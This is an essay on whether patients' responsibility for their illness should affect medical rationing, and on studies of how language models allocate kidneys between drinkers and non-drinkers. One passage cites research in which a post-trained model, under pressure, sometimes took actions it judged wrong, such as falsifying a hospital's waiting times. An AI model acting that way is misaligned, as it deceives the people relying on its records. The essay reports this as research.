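A rule against blaming patients has little effect if doctors have already excluded the patients it would protect. In AMA Journal of Ethics' *Liver Transplant Ethics* (2016), Natasha Dolgin, then a medical student, describes how a US hospital chose patients for liver transplants. A score calculated from three laboratory measurements, without regard to drinking, determined each patient's rank on the waiting list. But a committee that included surgeons, psychiatrists and social workers decided who could join the list, and a patient who relapsed into drinking could lose their place. An AI program that used only the score would ignore drinking, but it would rank only the patients on the list, which would leave out many drinkers.

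For decades, many transplant programmes required patients with alcohol-related liver disease to stop drinking for six months before joining the transplant waiting list. Doctors gave two medical reasons. Some livers recover when the patient stops drinking, so waiting can avoid an unnecessary transplant. The six months was also supposed to identify patients who would not relapse and damage the new liver.

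The first reason makes sense only for patients who can survive the wait, and many people with severe alcohol-related hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, cannot. In a French and Belgian study published in 2011, Philippe Mathurin and colleagues gave early transplants to 26 patients whom drugs had not helped. Six months later, 77% were alive, compared with 23% of similar patients who had no transplant. Under a six-month rule, about three-quarters of such patients would die before they qualified.

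Only three of the 26 patients went back to drinking during the study, but the doctors had chosen people with supportive families and a strong commitment to sobriety. The AMA's council had warned in 1993 that a supportive home is hard to define or to use fairly as a criterion. Selecting patients by family support also favours people who have not lost their families through drinking.

The second reason has some support. In a larger 2022 study by Alexandre Louvet and colleagues, 34% of patients with early transplants drank again within two years, compared with 25% of those who had first been sober for at least six months. The gap in heavy drinking was wider, at 22% compared with 5%. Survival after two years was similar, though damage from drinking can take longer to appear.

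Many programmes have since relaxed the six-month rule. The American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases advised in 2019 against selecting patients solely by how long they had been sober. US transplant centres still set their own requirements, so one centre can accept a patient whom another would turn down.

There is therefore a reasonable medical case for assessing each patient's risk of relapse, but a weak one for requiring everyone to stay sober for the same fixed period. If a hospital required six months of sobriety from a patient who had only two months to live and whom its own specialists expected to stay sober, the risk of relapse could not explain the refusal. The hospital might instead blame the patient, or fear that the public would stop donating organs if drinkers received them too easily.

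### Surgery for smokers and people with obesity

Parts of the NHS have delayed routine operations for smokers and people with obesity. In 2016 the local body that paid for care in the Vale of York planned to make patients with a body mass index of 30 or more wait up to a year unless they lost 10% of their weight. Smokers would wait up to six months unless they quit for eight weeks. NHS England, the national body above it, intervened, and the plan went ahead in modified form.

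The medical reason is strong for smoking. In a Danish trial published in 2002, Ann Møller and colleagues randomly assigned 120 smokers awaiting a hip or knee replacement to usual care or to counselling and nicotine replacement, starting six to eight weeks before surgery. Complications affected 18% of those who got help and 52% of the others. But the trial did not make surgery conditional on quitting, so its results are a good reason to pay for help with quitting but a much weaker reason to turn away somebody who tried and failed.

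The evidence for delaying joint replacement is weaker for obesity. Patients with a very high weight have more complications, but many still benefit greatly from a new joint, and a painful hip makes it harder to exercise. Michelle Dowsey and colleagues reported in 2022 that weight-loss surgery before a knee replacement cut the share of patients with complications from 37% to 15% in a trial of 82 people. That result doesn't show that telling patients to lose weight within a year would also reduce complications, because it is a very different treatment from surgery.

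Some requirements seem to be based on what patients deserve as well as on medical risk. *'There is no such thing as getting sick justly or unjustly'* describes British research in which clinicians set a weight-loss target for patients who wanted weight-loss surgery and required them to show "due diligence" by changing how they lived. Losing some weight first may make the operation safer, but having to prove effort is a separate requirement that could exclude the people for whom dieting has failed most completely.

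Money is another motive. The Vale of York body was in financial difficulty, and postponing operations saves money in the short term whether or not it improves anyone's health. An official who wants to cut spending may find smokers an easy group to delay because the public has little sympathy for them. Public blame would then affect who waits, even if the official doesn't blame smokers.

In its 2022 guideline on osteoarthritis, NICE tells doctors not to exclude people from referral for joint replacement because they smoke or have a high body mass index. Local NHS bodies should take such guidelines into account but don't have to follow every recommendation. A company supplying software to the NHS could therefore face national advice that conflicts with local policy.

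### Where the authority comes from

These authorities overrule many members of the public. Many people in England would deny publicly funded care to those who damage their own health, but NICE will not refuse a treatment for that reason. Defenders of NICE can say that it has a legal role, publishes its reasons and lets people object. In the late 2000s it invited comments for three months on a draft of its principles, and Hospital Healthcare reported that one of the questions was whether lifestyle choices should ever influence its decisions. NICE also set up a Citizens Council, a panel of members of the public, but iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016) explains that NICE's board decided how to use the panel's reports.

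NICE has defended its legitimacy with a theory called *accountability for reasonableness*, which the philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin developed in the 1990s. They started from the fact that reasonable people disagree about who should get treatment, and proposed four conditions for a fair decision:

- The decision and the reasons for it are public.
- Fair-minded people would accept that the reasons are relevant.
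- People can challenge the decision and get it revised.
- Somebody makes sure that the first three conditions are met.

Charlton (2021), in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*, found that NICE fell short of its own standard. The principles it adopted in 2020 devoted 45% of their text to procedure, up from 15% in the old ones, but omitted or barely mentioned several rules that affect which treatments get funded. They also dropped the old material on enforcement. The sentences about self-caused illness are clear by comparison, but they don't specify how much less effective a treatment has to be before a patient's behaviour can be taken into account.

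The Norwegian system has a stronger democratic basis because elected politicians debate the criteria. *Innstilling fra helse- og omsorgskomiteen om Helse for alle*, a 2025 committee report from Norway's parliament, records 30 written submissions and a hearing with 28 organisations. Members of three parties complained that the government had rushed the process and limited public debate, and voters who agreed could vote against the government.

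The AMA has a weaker claim to speak for the public. It describes its code as "widely recognized as authoritative ethics guidance for physicians", which may be true, but patients don't elect its council. The best argument for its rule on self-caused illness is the council's detailed reasoning, and the strength of that reasoning doesn't depend on who wrote it.

### Whether a developer can borrow it

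Suppose an English hospital buys a program to order its waiting list and instructs the developer to follow NICE's principle. The developer is carrying out a decision the hospital has the authority to make. A patient who objects can complain to the hospital, which can have the program changed. In this case the developer can rely on NICE, provided the program applies the exception as carefully as the principle.

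A company that trains a general chatbot on the same sentence, however, does so without a request from the NHS or supervision by NICE. Copying a public reason partly meets the first two of Daniels and Sabin's conditions, but the company still has to provide its own means of challenge and enforcement. The public consultations that AI developers have held so far did not let participants reverse a developer's decision.

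A developer that copies a medical authority's policy has also chosen which authority to copy. Its response to a change in that policy would help show its motive. If Sweden added the responsibility principle that its experts suggested in 2007, a developer that claimed only to follow Swedish policy would have to start giving weight to patients' past conduct. A developer that refused would be relying on the arguments against blame, and should say so.

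Agreement between countries is some evidence for those arguments. American doctors, an English agency and a Swedish commission all decided against penalising past conduct, and all had practical experience of rationing. But their decisions were not independent, because they share a medical culture and much of the same ethical literature. They also come from rich Western countries, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a hospital should do in the Philippines, where support for putting non-smokers first was highest.

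The rules can also lead to different decisions about the same patient. Suppose a patient will probably keep smoking, which would reduce the benefit of a treatment from ten years to nine. NICE's wording allows a committee to consider this. The AMA's council would probably ignore it as too small, and so would a Swedish hospital that counted only strong effects. A developer who wanted one program for all three countries could ignore small effects everywhere, because NICE permits committees to consider behaviour but doesn't require it. That wouldn't work where the law requires conduct to count. Israel, for example, gives registered organ donors some priority for transplants, which rewards conduct unrelated to their illness.

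An AI system that applied the medical rule of ignoring responsibility outside medicine could give bad legal or financial advice. Courts in many countries reduce an injured person's damages if their own carelessness contributed to the accident, and insurers in many places may lawfully charge smokers more for life insurance. The medical rule also doesn't settle whom a self-driving car should protect, for which Germany has separate guidelines.

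Part of the case against judging patients also depends on the doctor's role. The AMA's council worried that if doctors ranked patients by social worth, people would stop trusting them to put the patient first. An insurance assessor has no such relationship with a claimant, so a developer who adopts a medical body's filter should apply it only to treatment decisions unless there are separate reasons to extend it.

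## What current language models do with judgments of responsibility

Even if a developer never adopts a rule about patients' past conduct, its model will still respond to that conduct in a reasonably consistent way. Most recent models give a heavier and a lighter drinker an equal chance, which is closer to the medical codes than to the surveys. Slightly older models usually chose the lighter drinker.

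### Agreement about responsibility, disagreement about the kidney

Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, released between December 2024 and spring 2026. Seven of the models can answer either directly or after extended reasoning, in which the model first writes out intermediate steps. They tested those seven both ways, for a total of 19 configurations.

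In one set of scenarios, patient A has already been selected for the kidney because of patient B's unhealthy behaviour. The models rated B's responsibility from 1 to 5, as people had in the original study by Chan and colleagues.

| Is B responsible for... | People | All models | With extended reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the behaviour? | 4.42 | 4.43 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| the organ failure? | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
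| missing out on the kidney? | 3.56 | 3.37 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

With extended reasoning, the models' average ratings did not differ significantly from people's on any of the three questions. Models and people also responded similarly when patient B had stopped the behaviour after diagnosis. Stopping barely changed the ratings for the behaviour itself, but it lowered ratings of responsibility for missing out on the kidney by 0.89 points among models and 0.79 among people.

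In another set of scenarios, people and models chose whether to give the kidney to A, to B, or to one of them at random. In every scenario, B had stopped the behaviour, and a doctor expected B to do as well as A after the transplant. People chose A 67.6% of the time and B 3.2%, which leaves about 29% for the random option. Models chose the random option in 82.6% of trials. They chose A in 9.4% of trials with extended reasoning and 24.7% without it.

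A would have about an 82% chance of getting the kidney if a randomly chosen person decided each case (67.6% plus half of 29.2%), but at most a 59% chance if a randomly chosen model answer decided it. Models also rated deciding on the basis of B's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

Two models did not fit the pattern. Llama 4 Scout chose A almost every time and never chose at random, which makes it harsher than the public. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to people's answers overall, but it gave the kidney to B in about 20% of trials, which hardly anyone in the public did.

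The first half of an answer from one of the other models might mislead a doctor. It would attribute the illness partly to the patient's drinking, so the doctor could reasonably expect the recommendation to take that into account.

### What the patient knew

In versions of the same scenarios where B had no easy way of finding out about the risk, the models' ratings fell sharply, but people's ratings hardly changed.

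| Models' answers | B knew the risk | B had no access to the information |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the behaviour (1–7) | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| Responsible for the kidney failure (1–7) | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| Own fault for not getting the kidney (1–7) | 3.82 | 1.45 |
| Gave the kidney to A | 24.2% | 7.5% |

The gap between judgment and allocation is clearest in the column for a patient who knew the risk. Models held this patient about as responsible as people did, whose average ratings were 5.95 for the behaviour and 5.17 for the kidney failure. But the models gave A the kidney in only about a quarter of trials.

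Among models without extended reasoning, the share choosing A fell by about two-thirds when B had no access to the information. The drop was from 37.4% to 12.6% in the study's main text and from 30.6% to 10.3% in its appendix.

Models treated a patient who had been told the behaviour was safe much like one who had no information. It made little difference whether the bad advice came from a person or an AI system. In this respect the models' ratings fit the philosophical case for responsibility better than the public's do, since McMahan thinks people are responsible only for harms they could foresee. A luck egalitarian would accept much of the models' assessment of B but object that it so rarely affects who gets the kidney.

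### What extended reasoning changes

On the five-point scale, extended reasoning raised the ratings of B's responsibility for the illness by 0.36 points and for missing out on the kidney by 0.56 points. It also raised the share of random choices from 81.5% to 88.0%. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that reasoning widens the gap, but the change in allocation comes mainly from two of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate of choosing A fell from 32.8% of trials to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five models chose A in 5% of trials or fewer with or without extended reasoning, so their rates could not fall much further.

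Reasoning would typically have a small effect on a model's final choices. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) switched reasoning on and off in five leading models across 100 moral scenarios, and the models' yes-or-no verdicts changed in 1% to 9% of cases.

The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how they connect the two judgments. Hosseini and colleagues collected 450 responses from five configurations. In 279, the model rated B highly responsible and still chose at random, and 97% of those responses both acknowledged B's responsibility and cited fairness as the reason to set it aside. This shows that the models had not overlooked responsibility, but it is weaker evidence of why they chose as they did, because a model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer. The researchers also sorted the responses mostly by keyword, and for the two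 GPT models they used explanations given on request, because OpenAI doesn't release those models' raw reasoning.

### Ten sessions per condition

The researchers ran each configuration through ten sessions per condition and treated each session as one participant. Ten sessions with one model are much less informative than ten people, because a model tends to give the same answer each time. The typical configuration gave its most common rating 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the question. Hosseini and colleagues therefore base their statistical claims on differences between configurations, but 14 of the 19 configurations are seven models tested twice each.

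Ten sessions can also miss uncommon answers. A model that picks A 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of never picking it in ten independent sessions (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The kind of behaviour made almost no difference to the choices, so it is reasonable to combine the sessions on drinking, smoking and drugs. Over those 30 sessions, a model that picks A about 10% of the time has roughly the same chance of never picking it.

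The context of each question matters more than the small samples do. Each session included many similar scenarios, and the model could see its earlier answers. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, random choices fell from 83% to 64%. Equal chances remained the most common answer, but the 83% figure partly reflects the format. A hospital asking a model about one pair of patients would be closer to the fresh-conversation format.

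### Older models chose the lighter drinker

Dickerson and colleagues got nearly the opposite result from nine earlier models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1. They described patients only by age, drinks per day before diagnosis and number of dependants, and put the same 14 pairs to each model 60 times. When two patients differed only in that one didn't drink and the other had one or two drinks a day, eight of the nine models chose the non-drinker at least 98% of the time. (The published figures for the ninth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, seem to list the pairs in a different order, since they also show it preferring a 55-year-old to an otherwise identical 32-year-old.)

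Most models almost never chose a coin flip when offered one, while people given that option used it for about 30% of their answers. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" didn't change the models' behavior much.

Some of these models penalised heavy drinking more than the public did. In comparisons of the eight patients from the original kidney study, people gave more weight to age than to drinking, but several models gave more weight to drinking. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose a light drinker over a heavy one, whatever their age or health. Llama 3.3 chose a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily in 43% of comparisons, while human respondents did so in 63%. It chose a 70-year-old light drinker with skin cancer in remission in 51%, compared with 36% for human respondents.

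### Why the two studies disagree

The sentence saying that A was selected "on the basis of Patient B's negative attribute" might lead a model to object to the decision, but it can't directly explain the random choices. Although Hosseini and colleagues describe it as part of every scenario, their published prompts include it only in the set about responsibility, where nobody chooses a patient. The allocation prompt does include a question, straight after the choice, about whether using B's behaviour would be unfair, which could have a similar effect. But the random option remained the most common choice when the researchers asked about allocation alone.

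Five of the newer models chose the third option in most trials, whatever it was called. They chose it in 79.3% of trials when it was "decide randomly", 73.5% when it was "flip a coin" and 59.1% when it was "decline to choose".

Prognosis better explains why the results differed. Dickerson and colleagues did not say how well each patient would do, so a model could treat drinking as a sign that the transplant might fail. Hosseini and colleagues ruled this out with the doctor's statement, which left responsibility as almost the only reason to prefer A. Models could therefore treat blame the same way in both studies and still favour lighter drinkers in one and equal chances in the other.

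The conversation history may also have contributed. Most of the 14 pairs in the earlier study differed in age or dependants, and a model that had just made several such choices may have been more likely to choose again rather than flip a coin. When Dickerson and colleagues asked each question in a fresh conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped a coin on two of the pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 always did so on one.

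Finally, only Llama 3.3 was tested in both studies, so for the other models, a difference in results could come from the new scenario, the new model, or both. Researchers could separate these effects by giving the older and newer models the same pair of patients, with and without the doctor's statement. If the older models also chose at random once they knew the prognosis was equal, the difference would come from the scenario rather than from newer training.

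### How 3,960 decisions changed the models

A little further training can change a model's default behaviour. After Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 human choices between kidney patients, the models favoured lighter drinkers about as often as people did. The researchers trained the models both with and without a coin flip as an option.

| Model | Choices predicted, no coin (before → after) | Choices predicted, with coin (before → after) |
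|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54% → 69% | 41% → 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% → 74% | 46% → 59% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58% → 77% | 45% → 66% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56% → 72% | 41% → 56% |

When a coin flip was not an option, Qwen improved by 246 correct predictions out of 1,320. If people took 15 seconds per pair, as they did in the original kidney study, they could produce the training data in under 17 hours of combined work.

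The models learned the overall tendency better than its exceptions. They never flipped a coin before training and often did afterwards, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice. They also failed to flip a coin in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had. A model trained this way could therefore learn the public's penalty for drinking without learning which cases the public finds too close to call.

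Examples in the prompt had much less effect than training. Showing eight larger models 20 of a person's past decisions changed their accuracy in predicting the next 20 by −6 to +6 percentage points when a coin flip was not an option, and by −5 to +7 when it was. A simple statistical model fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82% accuracy without the coin flip and 76% with it.

Hospitals face this risk if they fine-tune a model on their transplant committee's past decisions to save the committee time. If the committee tended to pass over drinkers, the model would probably learn to do the same, even if it had given everyone an equal chance before. Nobody has yet tested whether such a model would still penalise a drinker when a doctor says that the drinker and the other patient have the same prospects. That test would show whether the model had learned to penalise drinking itself.

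### Where the preference for equal chances comes from

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (*pretraining*), which produces a *base model*. They then adjust its behaviour in *post-training*, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. The preference for equal chances could come from medical ethics in the pretraining text, from developers deliberately teaching it, or from a general caution about blame that models pick up when trained to avoid sounding prejudiced.

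Hosseini and colleagues doubt that post-training is the whole explanation. They note that models actively rate the use of B's behaviour as unfair, that the gap persists with extended reasoning, and that models give fairness as their reason. These findings suggest more than a habit of avoiding controversial answers. But post-training also shapes how models rate fairness and what they write when they reason, so it could have produced all three results.

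Caution about blaming patients could explain why models resisted the word "fault" more than people did, even when they rated B as responsible. It explains the high responsibility ratings less well, because a model trained only to avoid blaming patients would probably have given lower ones.

Medical ethics also only partly matches the models' choices. Under the American Medical Association's rule, a patient's contribution to the illness shouldn't affect allocation, whether or not the patient knew the risk, yet models chose A three times as often when B had known the risk. The same rule forbids judging patients by their social worth, but the models that Dickerson and colleagues tested gave heavy weight to serious past crimes.

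Other research suggests that pretraining and post-training both matter. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares base and post-trained versions across 14 models. It finds that base models represent several kinds of moral concern separately, and that post-training alters these representations differently in each model family. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that post-training made Llama more likely to put personal preferences ahead of cultural norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral less likely to. Neither result shows where a specific view about kidneys came from.

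More capable models may also differ more from the public on such questions. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models' moral judgments differed from those of a nationally representative human sample, and that the gap grew with the models' capabilities. The kidney results hint at the same trend, with random choices in 98% of the written-reasoning trials for the most capable models and 72% for smaller ones. But GPT-5.4-mini accounts for most of that difference, and on the Moral Machine's dilemmas, larger models' judgments were closer to people's.

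### An unannounced filter or an absorbed norm

AI companies may already have filtered out, without telling anyone, the preference against patients who contributed to their illness. Defenders of the public's preferences object to this kind of hidden filter. It is also possible that nobody at the companies made this decision, and that the models repeat what they learned from doctors' and ethicists' writing about rationing, much as a medical student does.

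Companies' published statements about their intentions leave both readings open. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that the rules governing AI behaviour should be public. Askell and colleagues explain that Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgment in Claude rather than impose strict rules, though it may add specific guidance on subjects such as medical advice. They also warn that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. Training a model not to stigmatise people with addictions could therefore also give it a rule about who should get a kidney, even if the company never considered that question.

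The best evidence would come from giving the same scenarios to a base model and its post-trained version. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows how to go further by comparing two models that started from the same Llama 3.1 weights. The version that Meta post-trained sometimes took actions under pressure that it judged wrong when asked as an observer. The test detected no such gap in the version post-trained by the research institute Ai2. The study tested temptations such as falsifying a hospital's waiting times, whereas in the kidney scenarios the models' choices were consistent with their ratings of fairness. The same comparison would still show whether post-training determines how a model treats a heavy drinker.

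| Test | Expected if models absorbed a medical norm | Expected if post-training added a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, same kidney scenarios | Already favours equal chances | Favours the less culpable patient more often |
| Two companies' post-training on one base model | Similar answers | Answers may differ |
| Scarce goods outside medicine, such as flood relief | Responsibility counts for more | Equal chances there too, if the filter is general |
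| Patients with equal prospects, one with a criminal record | Equal chances | Depends on what the developer trained |

If a base model already favoured equal chances, that would be strong evidence against the filter. The opposite result would show that post-training changed the preference, but not that anyone intended the change. To establish intent, researchers would need the company's instructions to the people who rate answers, its training examples and its internal guidance on medical questions.

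Whether a company intended its model's behaviour matters less for what the company should do next. Once it knows that the model gives heavy drinkers an equal chance, keeping that behaviour is a decision, and the company can publish it along with the reasons for it. A hospital that buys the model also needs to know about the behaviour, because the hospital's own rules may require something different.
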